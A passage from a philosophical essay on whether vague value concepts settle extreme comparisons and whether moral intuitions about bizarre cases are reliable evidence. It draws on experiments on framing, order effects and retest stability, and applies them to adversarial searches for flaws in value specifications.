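$$A \text{ is determinately better than } B \iff V_r(A) > V_r(B) \text{ for every } r \in R.$$

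If some readings put *A* higher and others put *B* higher, the concept leaves the comparison open. Philosophers of vagueness call this approach supervaluationism.

Suppose that a good life contains pleasure and meaning, that we can score each, and that only two readings of "a good life" are admissible. One weights pleasure at 0.7 and meaning at 0.3, and the other reverses the weights.

| Life (pleasure, meaning) | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
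|---|---|---|
| (9, 8) | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| (2, 3) | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| (100, 0) | 70 | 30 |
| (40, 50) | 43 | 47 |

Both readings rank (9, 8) above (2, 3), so that verdict is determinate, but they rank (100, 0) and (40, 50) differently. If pleasure has weight *q* and meaning has weight 1 − *q*, the life of pure pleasure, (100, 0), ranks higher exactly when *q* is greater than 5/11, or about 0.45. A specification with *q* = 0.7 ranks it higher, and a critic who finds this ranking absurd may just be using a different admissible reading.

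A defender can't dismiss a case merely because it is extreme. If we multiply the scores of the first two lives by a thousand, (9000, 8000) is still better than (2000, 3000) on every reading, because it has more of both goods. The readings can also give different verdicts on ordinary lives. For example, (7, 5) is better than (6, 6.5) on the reading that favours pleasure but worse on the one that favours meaning.

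The many-minds case can be partly determinate too. An hour at intensity 5 in the leaky computer could be worth anything from 5 units of pleasure to more than 5,000,000, depending on how one counts its minds. If all these counts are admissible, the computer contains more pleasure than one person who has an hour at intensity 3, whichever count one uses. But whether it contains more than a hundred people who each have an hour at intensity 6, for a total of 600 units, depends on the count. The competence premise can therefore hold for one comparison involving a strange object and fail for another.

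### Why extreme cases divide the readings

Alexander, a blogger, tries to explain why people agree so well about ordinary cases and so badly about extreme ones. He cites surveys of national happiness in which Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when they say how meaningful their lives are. Yet everyone agrees that a rich man with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Alexander concludes that "happiness" covers several properties that usually rise and fall together, with no formula for combining them.

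He imagines a child who learns the word "happiness" from examples like the rich man and the prisoner, which don't determine whether it means satisfaction with life or positive emotion. But if you ask her to compare a satisfied Finn who feels little positive emotion with a cheerful Costa Rican who is less satisfied, she will have an opinion, probably because of some accident in how she learned the word. Another child may have the opposite opinion, and the two could agree about so many other cases that they never notice the difference. One person's confident answer is therefore weak evidence that the shared concept decides a case.

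Alexander thinks morality works the same way. Different moral theories all condemn stealing from the poor and approve of giving to charity, because people judge a theory largely by whether it fits such cases. He jokes that utilitarianism, followed to its limit, fills the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality has us singing praises forever in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track as far as West Oakland and then run to opposite ends of the map.

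Suppose a machine has 100 points to divide between pleasure and meaning. The best division is (100, 0) on the reading that favours pleasure and (0, 100) on the reading that favours meaning, and each is the worst division on the other reading. A modest difference in weights hardly matters when the two goods occur together, but it produces opposite results once an optimiser can trade one for the other without limit. An adversarial search will tend to find the same cases as the optimiser.

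*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* disputes the assumption that pleasure and meaning go together. The most meaningful lives may be full of struggle. A company founder, for example, describes both unbearable stress and a passion for his work. The article then shows that it is just as easy to find examples in which pleasure and meaning go together or are unrelated.

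Alexander's explanation depends on the correlation between the two scores. If the scores follow a joint bell-shaped distribution with equal spread and a correlation of 0.8, the two readings agree on about 92% of randomly chosen pairs of lives. With no correlation they agree on 76%. With a correlation of −0.8 they agree on only 44%, and people would soon discover that they meant different things by a good life. The definition of determinacy doesn't depend on the correlation, since it concerns only whether the readings agree about the pair in question.

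### Whether there is a right answer anyway

Some philosophers would object that disagreement among readings shows only that we don't know which reading is correct. Timothy Williamson, in *Vagueness* (1994), argues that even "heap" has a sharp boundary. The way people use the word fixes the boundary, but in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. Someone who correctly calls a pile just above the boundary a heap would have said the same of a pile with one grain fewer, which isn't a heap. Their belief could so easily have been false that, on Williamson's view, it isn't knowledge.

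If Williamson is right, the concept always has a verdict and the competence premise is true. But the critic's argument still fails, because the reliability premise is then false in the same cases. People can't know which side of a hidden boundary a case falls on, so their judgment about it is poor evidence. Williamson's view is also harder to accept for separated criteria than for heaps, because it would mean that ordinary talk about good lives has already fixed whether the weight of pleasure is above or below 5/11, although nobody had any use for that fact.

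Ronald Dworkin held that even hard legal cases nearly always have right answers. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he discussed *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, an English case about a woman who suffered shock on seeing her injured family in hospital after a road accident. Caputo notes that several rulings fit the precedents. Dworkin's ideal judge chooses among such rulings by asking which one shows the law as a whole in its best moral light.

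Dworkin's approach gives us a good reason not to conclude too early that a concept gives no verdict. Suppose that people firmly judge (6, 4) to be a better life than (3, 8). Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give these lives scores of 4.6 and 6.5, so the judgment rules out that reading. On the only remaining reading, (100, 0) is determinately better than (40, 50), so one more ordinary judgment has settled a comparison that seemed open.

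Unfortunately, it is easy to invent a reading that reopens it. One such reading keeps the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 but stops counting either good beyond 10 points. It matches the old reading on every life with scores up to 10, so judgments about those lives can't distinguish the two. But it gives (100, 0) a value of 7 and (40, 50) a value of 10. Dworkin's judge would ask which reading is morally better. The author of a value specification can ask this too, but has to answer from the values of the same people whose values may not settle the case.

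Moral realists, who believe in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, have a different reason to expect an answer. Alexander exempts ethical naturalists, who take moral facts to be part of the natural world, from his problem. The usual model is again the word "gold", which according to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam refers to whatever underlying nature the ordinary samples share, so scientists can settle cases that earlier speakers never considered. "Good" may work the same way, but Shapiro and Roberts observe that this account applies only to worlds sufficiently like ours. Even Richard Boyd, who defended such a view of goodness in 1988, took goodness to be a cluster of mutually supporting properties, and accepted that such a cluster can have borderline cases with no determinate answer. And even if there is a moral fact about a case that people have no settled view of, the critic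 can't establish it by citing their judgment.

Bernard Williams took nearly the opposite position in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). He claimed that some situations are so monstrous that it is insane to expect moral reasoning to produce an answer, and complained that utilitarians would still have something to say about the difference between massacring seven million people and massacring seven million and one. A commenter under Alexander's post gives a milder version of this response. He answers "mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question, when faced with two repugnant options, and would rather keep the world out of situations where no moral choice is available.

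The concept in Williams's example gives a clear verdict. On every reading on which killing is bad, killing seven million and one people is worse than killing seven million, and the additional victim would surely agree. His claim is more convincing when the readings disagree, as they may when comparing a universe of blissful rats with a universe of endless hymns.

### Disgust at both options

A commenter named Paul raised an objection with Alexander that applies to the competence premise in general. Paul argued that if Alexander had no moral system that covered extreme cases, he should react to either version of utilitarianism with "meh, OK". Instead, both disgust him, and the disgust seems to come from a moral standard.

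Another commenter, gjm, replied that an immediate reaction isn't yet a moral judgment. Your first feelings about killing an animal may depend on how cute it is, even if you decide after reflection that cuteness is irrelevant. Similarly, both extreme worlds could horrify you even if your considered moral views don't cover either. A third commenter objected that he had an actual moral judgment that painlessly exterminating all sentient beings is evil, and so is filling the universe with meaningless ones.

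He can be right about both without a view on which is worse. Compare the lives (100, 0) and (0, 100) with a third life, (80, 80), which scores 80 on both readings. Each of the first two scores 70 on one reading and 30 on the other. So both readings rank the two extreme lives below the third, and disagree only about which of the two is worse. This is close to Alexander's own explanation that whichever line he follows, he ends up far from the other. Paul's objection shows that disgust can come from a real standard, but that standard need not rank the two things that disgust us.

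A critic of the total-pleasure formula should therefore use a comparison in which the formula ranks a repellent world above one that is better on every admissible reading of the concept. The competence premise then holds, however strange the repellent world is. If the formula instead ranks one repellent world above another, the concept may give no verdict for that ranking to contradict.

The commenters then asked what it means to have no view. One doubted that a person could lack a moral system, since moral judgments must come from somewhere. In reply, gjm imagined rerunning someone's life from the present until they answer a difficult question. If the answer changed from run to run because of irrelevant details, such as the person's mood, we might not want to call it their real opinion, even though we could always get them to state one. The other commenter then proposed that when unlimited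 time and argument fail to produce an answer, the person's judgment is that the options are incomparable. gjm thought they now differed only in terminology, and both accepted that calling two options incomparable doesn't mean they are equally good.

If (100, 0) and (40, 50) were equally good, a small improvement to either would make it the better life. But when (40, 50) is improved to (41, 50), (100, 0) scores 70 against its 43.7 on one weighting and 30 against its 47.3 on the other. The weightings still disagree, so (100, 0) is incomparable with both (40, 50) and (41, 50), although (41, 50) is determinately better than (40, 50).

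No formula that gives every life a single number can reproduce this pattern, because it would have to give (100, 0) the same value as each of the other two, which would make those two equal. Any specification that assigns one number to each world, such as total pleasure, must therefore rank some worlds, or make them equal, where people's concept does neither.

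## Whether judgments about bizarre cases are evidence

Someone can have a concept that settles a case and still judge the case wrongly, just as someone who understands multiplication can get 17 × 24 wrong. So even if a critic has shown that people's idea of a better outcome covers a case, the critic still needs the reliability premise, which is that people's judgment of the case is good evidence of what they value. Defenders of simple moral theories have long replied that the critics' cases are too strange for us to trust anyone's judgment of them.

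### The argument from unfamiliarity

The reply has four steps:

1. People formed their moral judgment on ordinary cases.
2. A bizarre case separates features that ordinarily occur together.
3. People who are asked about it respond to the familiar case that it resembles.
4. Their response is therefore poor evidence about the bizarre case.

In real hospitals, drugging people against their will goes together with fear, injury and the abuse of power. The forced bliss case removes these by stipulation and leaves only the refusal and the pleasure. The argument is that people who condemn the imaginary hospital are still reacting to what happens in real ones.

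Utilitarians developed this argument to protect their theory. H. J. McCloskey had imagined a sheriff who frames an innocent man to prevent riots that would kill many more people. T. L. S. Sprigge replied in 1965 that a horror of punishing the innocent is useful in the real world, and that we can't expect it to vanish when a philosopher stipulates that the usual bad effects are absent. R. M. Hare built the same idea into his theory in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He distinguished the intuitive principles we learn as children, which suit the situations we are likely to meet, from the critical thinking we use to choose between such principles and to decide cases where they fail. On this view, a critic who appeals to an audience's intuitions about a fantastic case is applying them to a situation they weren't meant for.

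If Hare is right, people's horror at the hospital is only weak evidence that the drugged world is worse. That doesn't show the drugged world is better, so a defender of total pleasure still has to find evidence for the view.

Elster (2011), in *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?*, separates two easily confused objections to strange cases. The first is that moral principles exist to guide action in this world, so it doesn't matter what they imply about other worlds. This denies the scope premise, and it doesn't help defend a specification for a machine that could bring strange worlds about. The second is that outlandish cases mislead our intuitions, which applies to such a specification as much as to any other.

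Edouard Machery gave the argument its most general form in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017). He accepts that we are usually good at telling right from wrong or knowledge from mere belief, but claims that philosophers' cases tend to have "disturbing properties" that stop these abilities from working. The cases are unusual, they pull apart properties that usually go together, and the details of the story are hard to separate from the question it raises. He offers this list as speculation. But according to the LSE Review of Books (2017), he thinks philosophers can't avoid such cases, because to choose between theories that agree about everyday life, they have to look for situations radically unlike it.

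An adversarial search has the same difficulty. Total pleasure mostly matches ordinary judgment when pleasure accompanies freedom, health and company, so a program that looks for the largest disagreements will tend to collect cases in which pleasure occurs without them. The search unintentionally selects cases that satisfy step 2 of the argument, which makes it important whether step 3 is true.

### Three replies

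Frances Kamm, who often uses long series of invented cases, defends them as a kind of controlled experiment. The philosopher changes one factor, holds everything else fixed, and sees whether the verdict changes. For example, two hospitals could be alike in every way except that only one hospital's patients asked for the drug. If people condemn only the other hospital, then whether the patients asked for it must make the difference. No two real hospitals would be so alike, so the philosopher has to invent them.

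The comparison with experiments also helps to sort the objections. *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (2022) borrows a distinction from social science between internal validity, whether an experiment shows what it seems to show about its own subjects, and external validity, whether the result holds elsewhere. Shelly Kagan raised a problem of external validity in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) when he pointed out that a factor that makes a difference in one pair of cases may make none in another, because factors can interact. *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* goes further, calling it "hopeless" to extract principles from an imaginary case and apply them to a real one.

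This objection is less damaging to a critic than to a designer. A critic of total pleasure needs only one exception, so it doesn't matter whether refusal counts for as much in other cases as it does in the hospital. It matters a great deal to a designer who responds by subtracting a fixed penalty from a world's value for every overridden refusal. The critic should worry instead about internal validity, because people may not be judging the hospital case as described.

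Another reply is that unusual cases needn't be hard. In *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, Herman Cappelen denies that unusualness is disturbing, since it is easy to describe cases that hardly ever happen. Suppose a man who has lost a bet releases three hundred wasps in a maternity ward. Probably nobody has ever met such a case, but nobody has trouble judging it. Many of the cases that divide philosophers are also quite ordinary, like the man who reads the right time from a stopped clock. So the defender of a formula can't dismiss a case just because it is rare. At most, the defender can argue that the case may mislead people by separating features that usually go together, and then has to say which features they are.

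Timothy Williamson argues that we judge imaginary cases with the same abilities we use on real ones. If we can recognise a wrong when a newspaper reports it, it would be odd if we couldn't when a philosopher invents it. On this view, distrusting our judgments about imaginary cases would mean distrusting all our judgments, including the ones that support total pleasure. Machery can answer that his complaint concerns only cases with the disturbing properties, and that people who judge ordinary cases well may still judge these badly. He needs evidence for this, and he finds it in experiments where people's judgments changed with something irrelevant, such as the order in which they read the cases.

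### Order and surroundings

The best-known of these experiments concerns knowledge. Keith Lehrer imagined a Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon has secretly implanted a device in his head that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. He thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is, but he has no idea why he thinks so. Lehrer thought that Truetemp clearly doesn't know the temperature. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, had people rate on a five-point scale whether he does. People were less willing to say that Truetemp knows if they had just read about a clear case of knowledge, and more willing if they had just read about a clear case of ignorance.

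This result was influential, but the evidence for it was always thin. A difference usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, and for the two comparisons here the figures were 4.3% and 5.4%. Adrian Ziółkowski repeated the experiment three times, once in Polish, and reported in *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) that he could not reproduce the effect. In another attempt, 1,626 participants also gave almost the same ratings whatever they had read beforehand.

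Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, reviews these replications and many others. He had expected the effects to be real, and he says he can't explain why they aren't. For instance, researchers had tried to change people's moral judgments by disgusting them with things like filthy desks and vomiting noises. Across 51 such studies with 5,102 participants, the average effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and it disappeared once the analysts corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. One study of 57 participants had found that a bitter drink made people's moral judgments much harsher. When other researchers repeated it with 1,137 participants, they found no such effect.

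The order in which people read dilemmas affects some moral judgments. Knobe accepts that people's answers to one trolley dilemma, in which a runaway vehicle will kill several people unless somebody sacrifices another, can depend on which dilemmas they read before it. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist* reports that philosophers' answers shift at least as much. But order matters only in certain kinds of cases, and researchers have had to work out why it makes no difference in so many others.

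People may be able to tell which of their own judgments are likely to shift. In two studies published in 2010, Jennifer Wright found that the order of presentation affected judgments of difficult cases such as Truetemp but not of clear ones, and that people were more confident in the judgments that stayed stable. If so, low confidence is a warning sign, and people searching for edge cases could record it along with the verdict. The later studies that found no order effect on Truetemp weaken her evidence, because they leave no shift in that case for low confidence to predict.

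Researchers still dispute whether judgments are also stable across cultures. Stich and Machery (2023), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accuse Knobe of giving, in an earlier paper, a "radically misleading portrait" of the research, and list studies in which groups do differ. Knobe, in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, grants that the differences exist but finds surprising similarity even in those studies. A real difference between groups wouldn't necessarily mean that anyone had judged badly, because the groups might value different things.

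### Wording

Changing the description of a case affects people's judgments more than changing the room where they read it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people that a disease was expected to kill 600 and offered them two programmes, one certain and one a gamble. When told that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% of a different group did when told that 400 would die under the same programme. McDonald (2021) pooled the published experiments on moral judgments that vary a description between good outcomes and the corresponding bad ones. The average effect was moderate, and it shrank but did not vanish after a correction for publication bias.

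An average framing effect doesn't show how many people would give a different answer. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, reviewed the experiments to find out, and estimated that about 80% of moral judgments stay the same when the wording changes. She concluded that framing effects don't show moral intuitions to be generally unreliable.

Her estimate depends on comparisons between different groups of people, however, and these can hide a lot of switching. In the disease experiment, 72% of one group and 22% of the other chose the certain programme. If everybody had answered both versions independently, at least 50% would have had to switch. But as many as 94% could have switched, 72% in one direction and 22% in the other, with exactly the same totals. In general, if the shares choosing an option under two wordings are *p* and *q*, then

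$$|p-q| \;\le\; \text{share who switch} \;\le\; \min(p+q,\; 2-p-q).$$

Comparing groups that each see a different version of a moral question shows only the minimum number of people whose judgments change with the framing. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore gave the same people both versions of several moral questions. They took their results to strengthen the case against relying on moral judgments.

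Even people who keep the same verdict may hold it more or less strongly when the wording changes. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that this alone is a problem for moral philosophy. It is also a problem for an adversarial search, because a change in strength is enough to move a case up or down the search's ranking. Landy, Lemli and colleagues found in six studies with 719 participants that people's ranking of two actions in a moral dilemma could also reverse depending on how the researchers asked for it, even when the ways of asking should have been equivalent (*Moral preference reversals*). Two searches could therefore produce different results about people's values merely because one collected ratings and the other collected choices.

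Knobe warns against concluding from this that moral judgment changes with every small influence. In most of the experiments he reviews on mood or surroundings, all participants read the same words. Participants in a framing experiment read different wordings, and people may have a stable reaction to each wording. The two reactions are inconsistent, so at least one is wrong, but people may well give the same two if asked again next week.

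### Asking the same person again

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people in Britain and the United States to judge the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, with only the characters' names changed. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether someone should sacrifice one person so that five could live. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. These reversals were large, averaging 3.56 points.

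| Dilemma | What the agent must do | Participants who reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant | Kill a healthy surgical patient for the organs | 8% |
| Footbridge | Push a man in front of a runaway railway car | 10% |
| Baby | Smother her baby so that soldiers don't hear it | 12% |
| Shark | Make noises that draw a shark towards another swimmer | 16% |
| Expedition | Cut a fellow hostage's throat | 16% |
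| Gas | Divert poison gas into a room with one worker | 20% |

The changed ratings are a concern because people don't seem to have had good reasons for them. Of the 241 people who answered a third time, those who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again. Only 16% said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals.

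The pattern in the table gives little support to the argument from unfamiliarity. A surgeon who kills one patient to save five is at least as far-fetched as a visitor to a chemical plant who flips a switch during a gas leak, yet fewer than half as many people reversed their answer about the surgeon. Judgments about sacrificial dilemmas also don't seem unusually unstable. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared them with responses to two questionnaires about everyday moral concerns and found similar stability on three measures. But all six dilemmas involve recognisable people in physical danger, so they tell us little about how stable people's judgments would be about a computer that is halfway through splitting in two.

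A more likely explanation for the reversals is that some questions are close calls. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had people decide which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 52 participants gave usable answers over up to ten sessions in two weeks. Each session contained sixty pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features rearranged so that people wouldn't recognise them.

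Three of the repeated pairs were easy to decide. In one, both patients would gain ten years of life, but one had waited seven years for a kidney and the other had waited one year and was morbidly obese. Over 99% of the answers to each easy pair favoured the same patient, and each person chose that patient at least 99% of the time on average. The other three pairs were harder. In one, an underweight patient had waited longer and had an elderly dependent, while an obese patient would gain ten more years of life and could work longer hours, and the answers split 53% to 47%. On the harder pairs, people made their own more usual choice only 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 people answered all six pairs the same way every time.

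The best predictor of changed answers was how close the decision was. The researchers estimated from each person's choices how much weight that person gave to each feature, then used those weights to score the patients. People changed their answers more often when the two scores were nearly equal. Haste didn't explain the changes, because on the harder pairs people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. For the pair with the underweight patient, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain the changes either, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five features.

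This supports Wright's suggestion that people can sense which judgments are unstable, although Boerstler and colleagues measured hesitation, not confidence. It also gives a better reason than strangeness to discount a judgment. Choosing between two kidney patients isn't bizarre, yet people contradicted themselves about one time in seven when the choice was close.

The instability also affects any model trained on such answers. Boerstler and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on each participant's choices from each session. On average, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. Some of the disagreement comes from having only sixty choices to learn from, since even models trained on choices that followed one rule perfectly agreed on only 89%. Even so, when a developer infers people's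 values from a single survey, the result partly reflects how they happened to answer that day.

### Steady groups and changeable people

The stable intuitions Knobe reports are compatible with these changeable answers. Suppose 100 people answer a question and split 50 to 50, and a week later seven people on each side have switched. Although 14% of them have reversed their judgment, the split is still 50 to 50, so comparing group averages would show no change. Most of the evidence in Knobe's review concerns groups, whereas Boerstler and colleagues measured individuals and say they did not assess whether the group's overall judgment was unstable.

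A search that averages many people's judgments of a case is therefore on firmer ground than one that relies on a single judge. Repetition can also help with a single judge, provided that the judge has a settled view. Suppose that somebody does have one but gives the opposite answer by accident with probability *e*. Two answers to the same question will then differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). If everyone were like this, the 14% of reversals in the dilemmas would correspond to an *e* of about 0.076. Asking three times and taking the majority answer would reduce the chance of error to

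$$e^2(3-2e) \approx 0.016.$$

But someone with no view answers at random, so *e* is 0.5 and the majority of three answers is as random as a single answer. Real groups probably contain both kinds of people. On the harder kidney choices, individual stability ranged from 100% down to 50%, the lowest possible score. The 86% average doesn't show how many people had a view but occasionally slipped and how many had no view.

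### Why wavering isn't the same as error

When people waver over a case, their verdict deserves less weight, but the case may still have a right answer. If you hold two stones of nearly equal weight, you may change your mind several times about which is heavier, even though one of them is. Similarly, a participant's values might favour the obese patient by a margin too small for the participant to detect reliably. Or there may be no margin, because the participant's concept of a fair choice doesn't settle the comparison. The participant's answers would change in the same way in either case. A defender of total pleasure can therefore conclude from the wavering that the critic's evidence is weak, but can't yet conclude that the competence premise fails.

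A firm verdict can also be wrong, and Knobe acknowledges this about stable intuitions. In one large international study, 47% of participants said that people could have free will in a universe where earlier events determine everything, and 53% said that they couldn't. The split was similar in every region studied. Whichever answer is right, about half of the participants got it wrong, and surveying more people in more countries would not have changed that.

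A single person's firm judgments can also conflict. In a post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Knobe gives the example of moral luck, in which two people behave identically but only one causes harm. He thinks that the one who causes harm deserves a lot of blame, that the other deserves relatively little, and that a difference in outcome alone can't affect how much blame a person deserves. These judgments can't all be true, but he holds each of them in every situation, so retesting him wouldn't show which one to give up.

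Evidence that judgments are stable doesn't refute Hare's version of the argument from unfamiliarity. If everybody mistakes a strange case for the same familiar one, they will all give the same wrong answer and keep giving it. Stability counts against Machery only because he inferred unreliability from judgments that shift. Someone who follows Hare instead needs evidence that people are responding to a feature the case doesn't have.

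For forced bliss, the defender of total pleasure has to name the familiar case that people are confusing with the hospital, and this is hard to do. The obvious candidate is a case where patients suffer or live in fear. But most people who condemn the hospital could repeat the story correctly, including the intense pleasure. They would give as their reason that all thousand patients had refused the drug, which is true in the story.

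## Whether those who run the search can judge what it finds

In the experiments on kidney patients and runaway railway cars, researchers chose the cases before anyone judged them, but an adversarial search chooses cases by the judgments they receive. A judge who is right about 99 candidates in 100 can therefore be wrong about most of the cases the search returns, even if the judge is as careful as before.

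### How a search collects errors

Suppose that the gap *d* between the specification's verdict on a case and the judge's has two parts,

$$d = g + e,$$

where *g* is a real mismatch with what people value and *e* is the judge's error. If the judge has no general bias, the errors on randomly chosen cases average out to zero. But a gap is more likely to be large if the error happens to widen it, so among the cases that the search keeps, the errors no longer average out.

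Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) describes the same problem in business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several projects and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the chosen project will tend to be worth less than its estimate, because the analyst is more likely to choose a project after overestimating it. If three projects are all worth nothing and each estimate has a standard deviation of one unit, the highest estimate will average 0.85. The expected shortfall is smaller when the projects' true values differ, but it is still 0.54 when they lie one unit apart. The paper originally gave this figure as 0.22, and Smith and Winkler corrected it in 2007.

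A search chooses from far more than three candidates. In a hypothetical example, a specification matches people's values perfectly, and a judge rates 100,000 cases on a seven-point scale, with bell-shaped errors that have a standard deviation of half a point. The largest gap between the judge's ratings and the specification's will be about 4.5 standard deviations, or more than two points. A critic would see a sharp disagreement with the specification that came entirely from the judge's error.

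Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which adjust an estimate for what was likely beforehand. In the simplest version, real mismatches and errors are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances σ<sub>g</sub>² and σ<sub>e</sub>². The expected real mismatch, given a measured gap of *d*, is then

$$E[g \mid d] = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_e^2}\, d.$$

If the two variances are equal, a disagreement of two points should count as one point. But σ<sub>e</sub> is hard to estimate, because retesting the judge reveals only the errors that change from one occasion to the next.

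### From 100,000 candidates to a few flaws

Many judges flag a case when the specification seems wrong about it. Suppose a search produces 100,000 candidates and the specification is actually wrong about 100 of them. If a judge flags 95% of those 100 and 1% of the rest, 95 flags are correct and 999 are false, so only about 9% of the flagged cases are real flaws.

A second judge with the same error rates can recheck the flagged cases. If the two judges make their errors independently, the second will repeat only about 10 of the 999 false alarms, and about 90% of the cases that both flag will be real flaws. But sometimes the case itself misleads people. Forced bliss would do this if readers were really reacting to ordinary hospitals rather than to the case described. If the second judge therefore repeats 80% of the false alarms, the share of real flaws will be barely higher among the cases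 both flag than among those the first judge flagged.

| Second judge | True alarms left | False alarms left | Share that are real flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Independent errors | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Repeats 80% of false alarms | 90 | 799 | 10% |

The most important assumption is that there are only 100 real flaws. If the specification were wrong about 10,000 of the candidates, the first judge would raise 9,500 true alarms and 900 false ones, so 91% of the flagged cases would be real. The same judge's flags are therefore much more trustworthy when the specification is bad than when it is good. As developers repair a specification, a growing share of the flagged cases will be false alarms, even if the judge stays equally accurate.

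The calculation also uses the same error rate for every case, but people make more mistakes on close calls, and a search tends to find those. The search also makes variants of the cases it keeps, so one misjudged case can lead to fifty misjudged variants, and 999 false alarms may come from only a few mistakes. The calculation leaves out cases that the concept doesn't decide, although a judge may well flag them.

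The flagged cases are worth checking even though only about 9% of them are real flaws. The search has reduced 100,000 candidates to 1,094 and kept 95 of the 100 real flaws. If checking one case takes an hour, that is little time compared with the harm a missed flaw could do if it ended up governing a powerful machine.

### The searcher's position

The person who runs a search often judges its results too, usually after reading many similar cases. Someone on their two-hundredth version of the forced bliss case may no longer notice what seemed wrong in the first, or may have started to see violated refusals in every case. The searcher also chooses how to describe each case. "A hospital drugs a thousand patients against their will" and "a hospital gives a thousand patients the happiest years of their lives, though they had declined" could describe the same event. A searcher who tries several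 descriptions and keeps the one that gets the strongest reaction is also searching over wordings, and this second search collects errors in the same way as the first.

A stake in the outcome can also change the error rates. Suppose a critic who hopes to publish a refutation still catches 95 of the 100 real flaws, but wrongly flags 2% of the sound cases instead of 1%. Fewer than 5% of the critic's flags will then be correct. A defender of the specification may be reluctant to flag anything, and might catch only 50 of the flaws while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the sound cases. About a third of the defender's flags would then be correct. A defender's flag is therefore better evidence of a flaw than a critic's, but the lack of a flag from a defender is only weak evidence that a case is sound, because the defender misses half of the flaws.

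Motives can also affect the checking. A defender who carefully re-examines every judgment that counts against the formula, but none that count in its favour, will find many mistakes. Correcting them will always help the formula, even though each correction may be sound.

### Whether expertise protects

Philosophers who use strange cases sometimes reply that experiments on ordinary people don't apply to them, because they have been trained to judge such cases. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and better.

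In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral dilemmas in varying order. The order affected all the groups' judgments by similar amounts. It also seemed to affect which general principles the philosophers accepted. One principle, the doctrine of double effect, implies that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Either 62% or 46% of the philosophers endorsed it, depending on which dilemmas they had read first.

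Three years later the same researchers looked for conditions under which expertise would help, reporting the results in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In one, the agent flips a switch that sends the boxcar towards a single person on a side track. In the other, the agent either pushes a hiker in front of the boxcar or drops someone there through a trapdoor.

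People who read about flipping the switch first rated it 3.2 on average (mildly good), while those who had just read about the push or the drop rated it 4.2 (mildly bad). Ratings of the push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. A search produces this kind of sequence when it follows a shocking case with milder variants, so the shock may lead a searcher to judge the milder cases more harshly than if those cases had come first.

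Philosophers were no less affected by order than the other participants. Half of all participants were told to think about other versions of each dilemma and had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order affected them just as much. The 40% of philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no more resistant to the effect. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two actions equally when the switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second. For other philosophers the figures were 42% and 52%. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that specialists do better.

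The experiment also varied whether disaster plans were described by how many people would "be saved" or how many would "die". On the first such question, 32% of philosophers chose the risky plan in the "saved" version and 79% in the "die" version, compared with 43% and 83% of the other participants. David Mandel had suggested that such answers might be reasonable if people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that the wording should then produce the same pattern when the question comes second, but answers to the second question were closer to an even split.

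Not all of their earlier findings held up. The order of the dilemmas made no detectable difference to whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, with 59% endorsing it in one order and 62% in the other. Horvath and Wiegmann also got mixed results in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a preregistered test of five framing effects. By their stricter standard, philosophers showed only one of the effects, the familiar one about lives saved or lost in a disaster. Laypeople showed that effect too, and their answers to a question about a shark also changed depending on whether it mentioned the five swimmers who would be saved or the fisherman who would be killed. But the overall difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers accept that the shark result might not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

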